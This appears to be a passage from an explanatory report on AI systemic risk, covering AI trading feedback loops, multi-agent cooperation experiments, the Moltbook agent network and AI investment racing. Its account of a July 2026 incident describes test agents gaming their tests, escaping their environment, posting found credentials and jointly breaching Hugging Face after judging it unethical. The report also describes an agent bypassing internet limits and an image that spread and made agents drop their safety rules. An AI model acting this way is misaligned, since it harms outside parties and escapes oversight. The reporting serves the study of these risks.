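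These results do not establish that language models are safe investors and learning programs are dangerous ones. The language model read the exact payment formula, which a real investor never sees, and it played only once, so it could not learn from a crash or a default. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and money from the description, fewer copies of the model chose to leave, so the wording also affected its choices. They did not test Q-learning programs and language models in the same fund, or different language models together, though a real market could contain all of them.

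### Selling by the same rule

Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated a nearer-term possibility in which AI agents manage the savings of millions of ordinary people. Each agent chooses which shares to hold, checks the client's risk and trades. Many also follow automatic safety rules. Some reduce a client's holdings when prices become more volatile, and others sell half of them after a 15% loss.

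Selling under these rules pushes prices down, which triggers more selling. As in the earlier loops, a loop gain of κ (kappa) multiplies the first fall by 1/(1 − κ). Kohli writes the gain as:

κ = π × ε × λ × α ÷ D

In this formula, α is the share of the market that agents manage, π is the fraction of that share managed under a selling rule, and ε is how much selling the rule triggers for a given fall in price. λ is how strongly sales move prices, and D is how much trading the market can absorb.

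In the full simulation, the gain stayed small. Kohli assumed, as studies of real trading suggest, that a sale four times as large moves the price only about twice as far. Each further sale therefore moves the price less, and the spiral slows. Even when he dropped that assumption, gave every agent a selling rule and put 20% of the market under their control, he estimated a gain of only 0.06, which would make a fall about 6% larger.

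Most of the damage came from agents selling at the same time in response to the same news. This resembles the common shock that Kaufman and Scott described for banks more than a chain reaction. Kohli measured the damage as the agent-caused five-day market fall that would be exceeded only 1% of the time. This fall was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% at 5%, and 2.2% at 15%. It was roughly one and a half to two times as large as with older automated advisers, which worked from the same views but reviewed each client only once a month, on different days. Average volatility hardly changed, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would miss the danger.

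### Does it matter if the agents share a model?

In Kohli's simulation, more competition between AI companies does little to reduce monoculture. He started from figures for September 2026, when one company had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use, and from research on how far different models agree. He calculated that all the agents together provided about as many independent views as two investors would, however many clients they served. If many companies had equal shares of the market, the number would rise only to 3.5, because different models still agree so much.

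Yet replacing the dominant company with ten equal ones made almost no difference to the size of market-wide falls. An agent that rates one share poorly usually buys another, so similar ratings across agents push individual share prices up and down without moving much money out of the market. The automatic safety rules move money out of the market, and they react to the same price changes whichever model an agent uses.

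Concentration mattered much more when something went wrong inside one model. Kohli gave falsely pessimistic information to the agents served by one company for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% if that company served about 80% of agents, but by 0.19% if it was one of ten companies of equal size. When every company received the false information, the number of companies made little difference.

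So the finding that concentration hardly affects market-wide falls depends on the models differing mainly in which shares they recommend. If most users of a popular model received advice to sell all their shares, the result would be closer to that of the experiment with false information.

Kohli also replayed the daily returns of 20 large American companies in past crises, with agents added to 10% of the market. The table shows how much deeper the worst fall became.

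| Period | Worst fall without agents | Change with agents, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, collapse of Long-Term Capital Management | 25.3% | +2.5 (± 0.6) |
| 2000–01, dot-com crash | 26.3% | +1.1 (± 0.8) |
| 2008, financial crisis | 67.8% | −1.5 (± 0.3) |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | +1.8 (± 0.4) |
| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2% | +0.9 (± 1.5) |
| 2020, start of the pandemic | 39.7% | +8.6 (± 1.1) |
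| 2022, bear market | 17.8% | −0.2 (± 1.0) |

The agents made sudden crashes worse, especially the one in 2020. In slower declines, such as the one in 2008, they sold early and started buying again before the market reached its lowest point.

These numbers show what could happen under a set of assumptions and are not forecasts. The simulation used real share prices from 1990 to 2022, but its agents followed simple rules and were not language models. It included no traders who could spot the agents' sales and profit by buying, although such traders might also sell ahead of them. The share of the market under agents' control and the number of clients who would use each safety rule were both guesses. The figure for chatbot use covers everything people ask chatbots, so it may be a poor guide to who will manage their savings. Kohli acknowledges that such agents do not yet trade enough for the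 results to be checked against real trading.

### What have supervisors seen so far?

Financial supervisors have warned about correlated AI behaviour for several years, but mostly as something that could happen. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms with similar models might take similar positions and then react alike under stress. It also said a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act in ways that make them more likely.

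In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, about three-quarters of financial firms said they already used AI, but only about 2% of the uses they reported involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey also found that firms relied heavily on a few outside suppliers. A problem at one supplier could therefore disrupt many firms at once, but this reliance doesn't show that firms trade alike.

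The European Systemic Risk Board monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. In a 2025 report for its Advisory Scientific Committee, Cecchetti and colleagues listed features of AI that could make existing financial risks worse, including the similarity of models, the speed of AI systems and the difficulty of understanding their decisions. This report, too, is about possible effects and does not identify a crisis that AI has caused.

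Supervisors would find it hard to go beyond warnings and measure the risk with the information they now have. They can see who traded and at what price, but not whether a fixed rule, a Q-learning program or a language model made the decision. Anand and colleagues therefore want firms to report which kinds of AI they use and how they trained them.

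## What do groups of AI agents do that single agents do not?

The programs in the last section affected one another mostly through prices and orders. AI agents built on language models can also send messages, share files, assign tasks and vote, so they have more ways to help or harm one another.

A group of agents can do more than a single agent even if its members never interact. Suppose 700 agents each have a 0.5% chance of finding a password that somebody has left on a public website. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 97%, whether or not they can communicate. If they work in isolation, three or four of them will have the password on average, but if they share a message board, all 700 can use it. To measure what interaction adds, researchers therefore have to compare the group with the same number of agents working separately, not with a single agent.

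### Three failures and seven risk factors

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together, like two drivers who swerve towards the same side of the road. In conflict, agents whose goals only partly overlap miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. Examples include wars and fishing boats that empty a lake. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as some pricing programs do.

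They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures.

| Risk factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | A buyer's agent can't tell whether the seller's agent is bluffing, so a deal that would suit both falls through |
| Network effects | A news story becomes a little less accurate each time an agent rewrites it and passes it on |
| Selection pressures | Users keep the agents that win negotiations, so aggressive agents become more common |
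| Destabilising dynamics | Trading programs sell because other trading programs are selling |
| Commitment and trust | Two agents would gain from a bargain, but neither can show that it will keep its side |
| Emergent agency | Several models each do a harmless-looking part of a task that all of them would refuse as a whole |
| Multi-agent security | One hijacked agent sends malicious instructions to the agents it works with |

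Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and the other to pull over to the left, following Indian conventions. Together, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting conventions, the result doesn't show how often such conflicts will happen. But each model followed its own country's rule, so testing it alone against that rule would not have revealed the problem.

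### How errors spread through a network

In another experiment, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as humorous or for teenagers. After each rewrite, the model used the new text to answer ten factual questions about the original article. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at first to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

That is a loss of roughly 6% per rewrite, which an editor who checked only one rewrite might accept. A newer model would probably lose less, but even at 1% per rewrite, accuracy would fall to 60% after 47 rewrites.

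Agents in a group can spread a message that causes each recipient to pass it on. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues in which a single doctored image spread through a simulated network of up to a million agents. Each agent that received the image began to ignore its safety rules and passed the image on in ordinary conversation. The time the image took to spread grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of infected agents doubles every round, for example, it takes ten rounds to reach a thousand agents and twenty to reach a million.

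How far something can spread also depends on the number of connections between agents. In a very large network with random links, agents form many small, separate clusters if each has 0.9 links on average. At 1.1 links, about 18% of the agents belong to one giant cluster, at 1.5 links 58%, and at two links 80%. A gradual increase in connections can therefore cause a sudden change in how far something can spread, which physicists call a phase transition. Hammond and colleagues warn that one update from a model developer could accidentally connect a vast number of agents.

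The agents can also change the network themselves. On one online forum, bots that were meant to enliven the discussion began talking mostly to each other and sidelined the human members.

### Why learning agents may never settle

Under modest conditions, a Q-learning program alone in an unchanging environment will eventually find the best policy. That guarantee no longer holds when other programs are learning too. In rock-paper-scissors, a program whose opponent favours rock will learn to play paper. The opponent then learns to play scissors, the first program switches to rock, and the two can repeat this cycle indefinitely.

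Such cycles can keep a market's rules from working as intended. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to it. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which automated bidders adapted to one another and never settled on these honest bids, which the auction is designed to produce.

Learning can also produce chaos, in which tiny differences grow until nobody can predict the outcome. If an error of one part in a billion doubles at every step, it becomes as large as the quantity itself after 30 steps. Measuring ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only three or four steps. In mathematical models, chaos can become the norm as the number of learning agents increases. Hammond and colleagues know of no case in today's leading AI systems, so for now the concern is theoretical.

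A more ordinary problem is that agents keep changing the conditions that other agents were trained for. An agent that has practised negotiating only with polite opponents may be badly overconfident when it meets a ruthless one.

### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim to test whether language models can share a limited resource. In one version, five agents fish for twelve months in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than five tons are left, the fish population collapses.

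The agents can catch ten tons each forever, because the 50 tons left will grow back to 100. But suppose each takes one extra ton in the first month. The 45 tons that remain grow to 90. If everyone then goes back to ten tons, the lake holds 80 tons in the third month, 60 in the fourth and 20 in the fifth, when it can no longer supply the usual catch. The shortfall from 100 tons doubles every month, so the loop gain is 2. The agents could have repaired the damage by catching eight tons each in the second month, but they would all have had to notice the problem and agree to catch less.

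Most of the fifteen models failed to preserve the resource. The best, GPT-4o, preserved it for the full year in 53% of runs across the fishing game and two equivalent games about sheep and pollution. Many smaller models destroyed it in the first month. Discussion reduced overuse by 21%. Reminding the models what would happen if everyone took too much also helped.

Piatti and colleagues also added a selfish newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents that had already spent three months together. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. But the group could sometimes correct one member's behaviour. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first and then cut back after the others talked to it.

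Stronger models can have this effect on weaker ones. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing experiment and confirmed that large models could cooperate while small ones usually failed without the reminder. When they mixed DeepSeek-V3, a strong model, with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the weaker agents tended to adopt the stronger ones' restraint. They tried only two mixtures, with five runs of each.

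### Do newer models share better?

In some games, groups of AI agents can sustain a shared resource. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of a model share a pool of $120. Whatever remained doubled each round, up to $120. Five models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and o3, made the pool last all twelve rounds in each of their five runs, but o4-mini did so in only two.

Better models can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o survived only about half the time in GovSim. Borah's game also makes restraint easier. The agents share a reward for money left in the pool, so an agent that takes $3 earns one point but immediately loses three-quarters of a point. A GovSim agent that leaves fish in the lake gets nothing for them until later.

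Borah then gave one agent more power. A "boss" could take no more than the others but chose last, after seeing what they had taken. This change alone reduced the number of runs o3 survived from five to two, and the number GPT-4o-mini survived from five to none. A "king" also chose last but could take everything that was left. GPT-5 survived every run with a boss but none with a king. All four agents were copies of the same model, so testing that model among equals would not have shown how it behaved with power.

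Scarcity is another common cause of failure. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) manage households that drew on a shared energy reserve. The agents were instructed to keep their own electricity running and could not communicate or see what the others took.

The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full. If it could hold 100 units and gained 10 per round when half full, it would gain only 7.5 when a quarter full. Households that took 12 units every round would exceed the refill by 2 when the reserve was half full and by 4.5 when it was a quarter full, so depletion would speed up. All three models preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than the fastest refill rate. When demand was 20% higher than that rate, their requests averaged 21% above it over the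 first twelve rounds, and the reserve had dropped below half full by rounds five to seven.

The agents could have avoided this by using less. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely self-interested households would have preserved the reserve, as long as they valued service in the next round at 95% of service now. They call the result a coordination failure, but their calculation suggests that shortsightedness was part of it. If a single agent with its own reserve also ran it down, interaction would not be the main problem.

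Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested whether making rules helps a group of agents survive. Five agents in a fishing game could write laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them. When there were enough fish for all five, the share of runs in which the group lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five, laws hardly helped, with one group in 40 succeeding compared with none without laws.

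The agents often proposed expelling a member to save the rest, but usually voted against it. A starting treasury of 100 units worked better, raising the success rate in the scarce lake to 27.5%. In ten of the eleven successful runs, all five agents stayed to the end, though they still had to pass laws to share out the money.

Other experiments found varying levels of cooperation. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes a simulated water auction in which agents bid more aggressively when water was scarcer, so fewer survived. It also cites games in which agents never cooperated again after a single betrayal. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which later generations of agents inherited successful strategies. Cooperation stayed at around 80–90% among Claude agents, started at about 70% and declined among GPT-4 agents, and was often below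 60% among Gemini agents.

### Social networks without people

In 2026, researchers could study a large social network for AI agents that was not built as an experiment. People use OpenClaw to run their own AI agents, and Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a Reddit-like forum for these agents. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) reports more than two million monthly users for OpenClaw and 770,000 registered agents on Moltbook, of which only about 12% were active in the period studied. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents.

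The agents on Moltbook posted a great deal but rarely held conversations. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from roughly the platform's first 40 days. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocated, compared with 22–60% on human platforms, and about 65% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post above them. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that the network as a whole resembled human networks in some ways, such as having short chains of contacts between members. A map of who replied to whom could therefore make the agents look more sociable than they were.

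Attention was also very unequal. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that a tenth of the posts received almost 97% of the upvotes. Agents rarely succeeded when they tried to solve tasks together, and Ruan cites a success rate of 6.7%.

It is hard to tell how much of this was the agents' own doing. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes Moltbook as having no human users in the loop. But *Let There Be Claws* (2026) points to weak or absent checks on whether a person or an agent ran an account, and concludes that public records can't separate human prompting from independent behaviour. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used other clues, such as how regularly an account posted, and traced the much-publicised talk of AI consciousness to accounts with clear signs of human involvement.

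Discussions that people had started drew more replies at first but faded faster than the others. In both kinds, activity fell by more than half with each further level of reply, so the loop gain was well below 1. This suggests that the agents were not driving each other to ever more activity.

Even when an agent writes a post itself, its owner may have shaped it. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces rules that tell a Moltbook agent to post freely, take positions and start conversations without waiting for a human. If thousands of owners install similar rules, their agents may look like a movement even though none has influenced another. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored gentle advice, such as to stay on topic, until it became a step in the checklist they followed.

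The better-documented harms were ordinary security failures. Ruan mentions 1,184 malicious add-ons in the library from which OpenClaw agents get new skills, and a leak of 1.5 million access tokens (the keys that let agents log in). A shared library lets a malicious add-on reach many agents even if they never exchange messages.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. According to OpenAI, the main model involved was an internal research model, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

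The fullest account of how the agents worked together is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

Some of the tests were impossible by mistake, and many agents given one of these began looking for a way to cheat. On 8 July, one agent used a shared software store to set up a message board. More than 50 others joined within hours, and about 1,200 eventually took part, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. The agents got out of their test environment by exploiting weaknesses in shared infrastructure.

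On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal data. After another agent reproduced the method, hundreds of agents left other projects to join in, and that afternoon one of them ran its own code on the servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how ExploitGym scored their work, not for the answers.

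The board made each discovery available to hundreds of agents, as with the password, and preserved information after the agents that had found it stopped running. But individual agents made the main discoveries, and many had started trying to cheat before they found the board, so the group didn't create that tendency.

Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own test but would give the others useful information. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. While it was active, one coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all task assignments on the board. METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

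The board probably changed what agents were willing to do as well. Of 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in because they expected it to help their "peers". At least one agent refused because it judged the attack malicious. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have attacked Hugging Face if they had found the same credentials alone.

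The group also wasted an enormous amount of effort because of a false belief. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any test, but they didn't submit these flags because they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents checked one another's technical discoveries, but they didn't check this assumption, even though most of their work was based on it. Older members passed it on to newcomers and warned them not to look at the flags, which left fewer agents able to find out that it was wrong.

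METR is unsure how much the coordination helped overall. The agents sometimes got into conflicts, and during the period METR examined, they never found a general way to fool the scorer. The investigation was limited because METR relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and because OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information. METR states that no undisclosed removal affected its conclusions.

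There was a sign of trouble before the message board. OpenAI's technical report records that agents used the software store to communicate in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

### From simulations to the world

Small changes in wording can greatly alter the results of a simulation. Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would remove one of them from the group. The share that approved their own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on a single sentence added to the instructions. In a separate test, a law to expel a member passed 8% of the time when the preview named the member who would be removed immediately, but 55% of the time when the removal would happen later. A survival rate from such a game therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, and it may not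 carry over to an agent with a different owner.

Many of these experiments also use copies of one model. Copies may predict one another and cooperate more easily, but they may also all make the same mistake. An open network like Moltbook is closer to the mixed groups that Curvo and colleagues tested, while the Hugging Face incident, in which one model did most of the work, is closer to a simulation with copies. Companies that run thousands of copies of their own agent may well have to deal with groups of copies more often than mixed groups.

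Human communities that share fisheries and pastures often rely on monitoring, penalties that start small and ways to settle disputes. The energy experiment had none of these, and its agents couldn't talk to each other, so it shows only what can happen without institutions. Real networks may not have them either. Ruan listed 64 functions that an agent society should have, such as enforcing rules and judging disputes, and found evidence of at most 19% of them in OpenClaw. The list comes from a sociological theory that other researchers might reject, so the missing functions are more informative than the percentage.

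Agents in the real world operate alongside others who have their own institutions. On 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish, and activity on the ExploitGym board dropped. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day.

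## How do investment, computing power and rivalry drive one another?

OpenAI could run tens of thousands of agents in one test because it had enough compute. AI companies pay for compute partly with current revenue and partly with money from investors who expect future revenue. Investors' expectations are therefore also part of the feedback loop between revenue, compute and rivalry. AI models add another loop because they now do some of the research used to develop their successors.

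### From revenue to compute and back

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator, a step towards selling shares to the public. The table uses figures from the filing as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. American rules require the annual figures in such a filing to be audited, but not the half-year figures.

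| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Audit required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | Yes |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2,980 million | Yes |
| 2025 | $4,585 million | $8,060 million | Yes |
| First half of 2026 | $16,286 million | $693 million | No |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but about 90% of it came from the company's rising value. Anthropic had raised money through notes and similar contracts that investors can turn into shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did these contracts, and accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss.

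Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in the half-year, about 55% of its revenue, so its sales already cover the compute it uses today. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* adds up the contracts named in the filing to roughly $637 billion, about 14 years of revenue at the rate of the second quarter of 2026. Some of these contracts run for years (the one with Google lasts until 2033), but Anthropic can pay for this future compute out of sales only if it keeps growing fast.

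The largest buyers of AI equipment are the "hyperscalers", companies such as Microsoft and Google that run enormous data centres. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, estimates in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that the five largest will spend over a trillion dollars on AI from 2025 through 2026, a total that includes forecasts. This spending is growing faster than the companies' earnings and spare cash, and some of them have begun to borrow.

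### Why sensible companies can spend too much together

BIS suggests that the companies may be spending so much because they expect only a few winners. In a textbook model of this kind of contest, several firms compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. With two firms, each does best by spending $25 billion if the other does the same. With five, each spends $16 billion, for a total of $80 billion. Any firm that alone spent less would lower its expected profit, although all five would be better off if they all halved their spending.

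*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, applies a more detailed contest model to company accounts and published deals. It estimates that AI firms invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, and about three times as much if customers respond less to lower prices. The estimate assumes that the winners will take most of the market. If many companies can earn a good return at the same time, the same spending may be reasonable.

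### Suppliers that finance their own customers

In November 2025, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a deal in which Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Nvidia-powered computing capacity from Microsoft. If both suppliers invest the full amount, their money could pay for half of these purchases.

BIS calls such arrangements circular financing. They can make good business sense, and car makers also lend to people who buy their cars. But this financing makes the supplier's sales a less reliable measure of how much customers would buy with money from elsewhere. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both the sales and the value of its investment.

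Circular financing also makes sales more sensitive to outside investment. Suppose suppliers put a third of every dollar of sales back into their customers, who spend all of it on more supplies. The loop gain is one-third, so $10 billion from outside investors eventually produces $15 billion of sales, and sales fall by the same amount if those investors withdraw the $10 billion.

Outsiders can't easily tell how large this effect is, because companies disclose little about the terms of many deals. BIS warns that borrowers may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender, and that some long leases on data centres let the hyperscaler leave early. The builder of a data centre may therefore have a less reliable tenant than its lenders think.

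### What would happen if valuations fell?

The BIS describes how the investment cycle could reverse. If returns disappoint, investors become less willing to provide money, so hyperscalers cut their spending. Chip makers, construction firms and smaller AI companies lose revenue, and some can't repay their debts. Lenders then become more cautious with other borrowers, including small firms outside AI. Households that own shares feel poorer and spend less.

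Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gave a similar warning in a letter to G20 finance ministers in August 2026. According to the FSB's summary (2026), he was concerned that investors were borrowing more to buy shares amid high valuations, concentrated markets and optimism about AI. Such borrowing could lead to forced sales, as central bankers feared with Long-Term Capital Management.

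By November, the US Federal Reserve had quantified some of these links. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* reports that seven large technology companies had over $2 trillion in guarantees and contract commitments, compared with less than $1 trillion of debt on their balance sheets. The largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, utilities and related borrowers.

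The loop began to reverse in October, when shares in AI and technology companies fell around the world as investors began to doubt that data centres would pay off quickly enough. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week. Yet Meta was still trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX had just signed a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers. Money was still available despite the lower valuations, so the loop had not yet fully reversed.

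There are also reasons to expect a milder outcome. In January 2026, BIS staff judged in *Financing the AI boom* that the risks to financial stability appeared moderate, though debt has kept building up since then. In November, the European Central Bank said that euro-area banks were well placed to absorb shocks, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil*. It was more worried about investment funds and other non-bank lenders. Earlier booms in railways and the internet ended in recessions but left behind useful tracks and cables, whereas AI chips age much faster.

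### A model of a race

Companies that overspend mostly risk their investors' money. If they also take fewer precautions to save time, other people bear part of the risk. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins without one. Here e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

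Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's skill, even its own. A team that lowers its safety slightly, by d, raises its chance of winning by d/μ. Winning is worth e × s more to it than losing. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by d. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = μ ÷ (n × e)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses full safety. Otherwise, each additional team lowers s.

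If all the teams know one another's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level lower than s − Δ. This is worthwhile if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, the payoff it gets by letting the leader win. The leader can therefore stay ahead only with a safety level of Δ ÷ e or less (again up to a maximum of 1), which means that a team with a small lead can take few precautions.

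The table gives the average chance of disaster when μ is 1. At that value, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in skill by dropping all precautions.

| Enmity and knowledge | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5, teams know nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| e = 0.5, teams know everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |
| e = 1, teams know nobody's skill | 50% | 80% |
| e = 1, teams know everybody's skill | 67% | 83% |

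More knowledge raises the risk in every case, because teams that know the race is close take fewer precautions. Risk falls as μ increases, because it becomes harder for a careless team to overtake a skilled one.

The percentages depend on strong assumptions and are no guide to actual AI development. Under these assumptions, the race happens once and has one winner. Precautions always slow a team down, although in practice a company may also lose time or customers because its model is unsafe. The teams can't make agreements, and before the finish they never see a small accident that might change their minds.

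### What did the companies do in 2026?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the leader's choice in the racing model, where the size of the lead limits how careful the leader can be.

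The events of that summer fit the model less well. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

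In September, another OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company had paused the remaining training of its most capable models and their use of tools. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

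In the racing model, a company with rivals close behind would not pause alone. But each of these pauses followed an incident or a bad test result, and the model leaves out such warnings. A company whose agents have just attacked somebody else's servers has learned that its precautions are worse than it thought. It may also fear lawsuits, regulators and the loss of customers. The pauses are therefore good evidence that companies sometimes slow down despite rivalry, but weaker evidence that they would do so without a warning.

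In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

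Altman's promise shows how companies can escape the trap in the model. A company loses less of its position by taking a precaution if its main rival takes it too. Outside evaluators could help by telling each company whether the others were keeping their promises. The racing model's warning about knowledge does not apply to this information, because the model covers only knowledge of rivals' skill.

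In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share filing to mean that the company will accept the evaluators, but that any slowdown must apply across the industry. He also reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve AI. So far, companies have been willing to stop for weeks on their own, but none has shown that it would accept a long delay while its competitors carried on.

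### When would AI research speed itself up?

Most technologies help improve themselves a little, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* when this would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress would keep getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing.

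Their central loop runs from better algorithms to more capable models, from those models to more research, and from more research to better algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

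The product of the three factors is the loop gain. Cunningham and colleagues set the first factor to 1, because algorithms and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They estimate the last factor at 6.5, from the link between compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. For the loop gain to exceed 1, the middle factor must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional point on the index, roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would therefore have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

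No company publishes that figure, so the estimate is rough. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Models then gained 16 points on the index, and Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the threshold of 15%, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated. Other technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points would mean a gain of only about 4% per point. But the gain from each new model has probably been rising, so this average may understate the gain from the latest model. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

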